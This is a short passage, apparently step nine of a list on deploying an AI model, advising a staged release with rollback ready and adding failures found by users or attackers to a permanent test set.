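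9. Release the model to a small share of users first, with the old version ready to restore. When users or attackers find a failure that the tests missed, add it to the permanent set and write new tests for similar failures.
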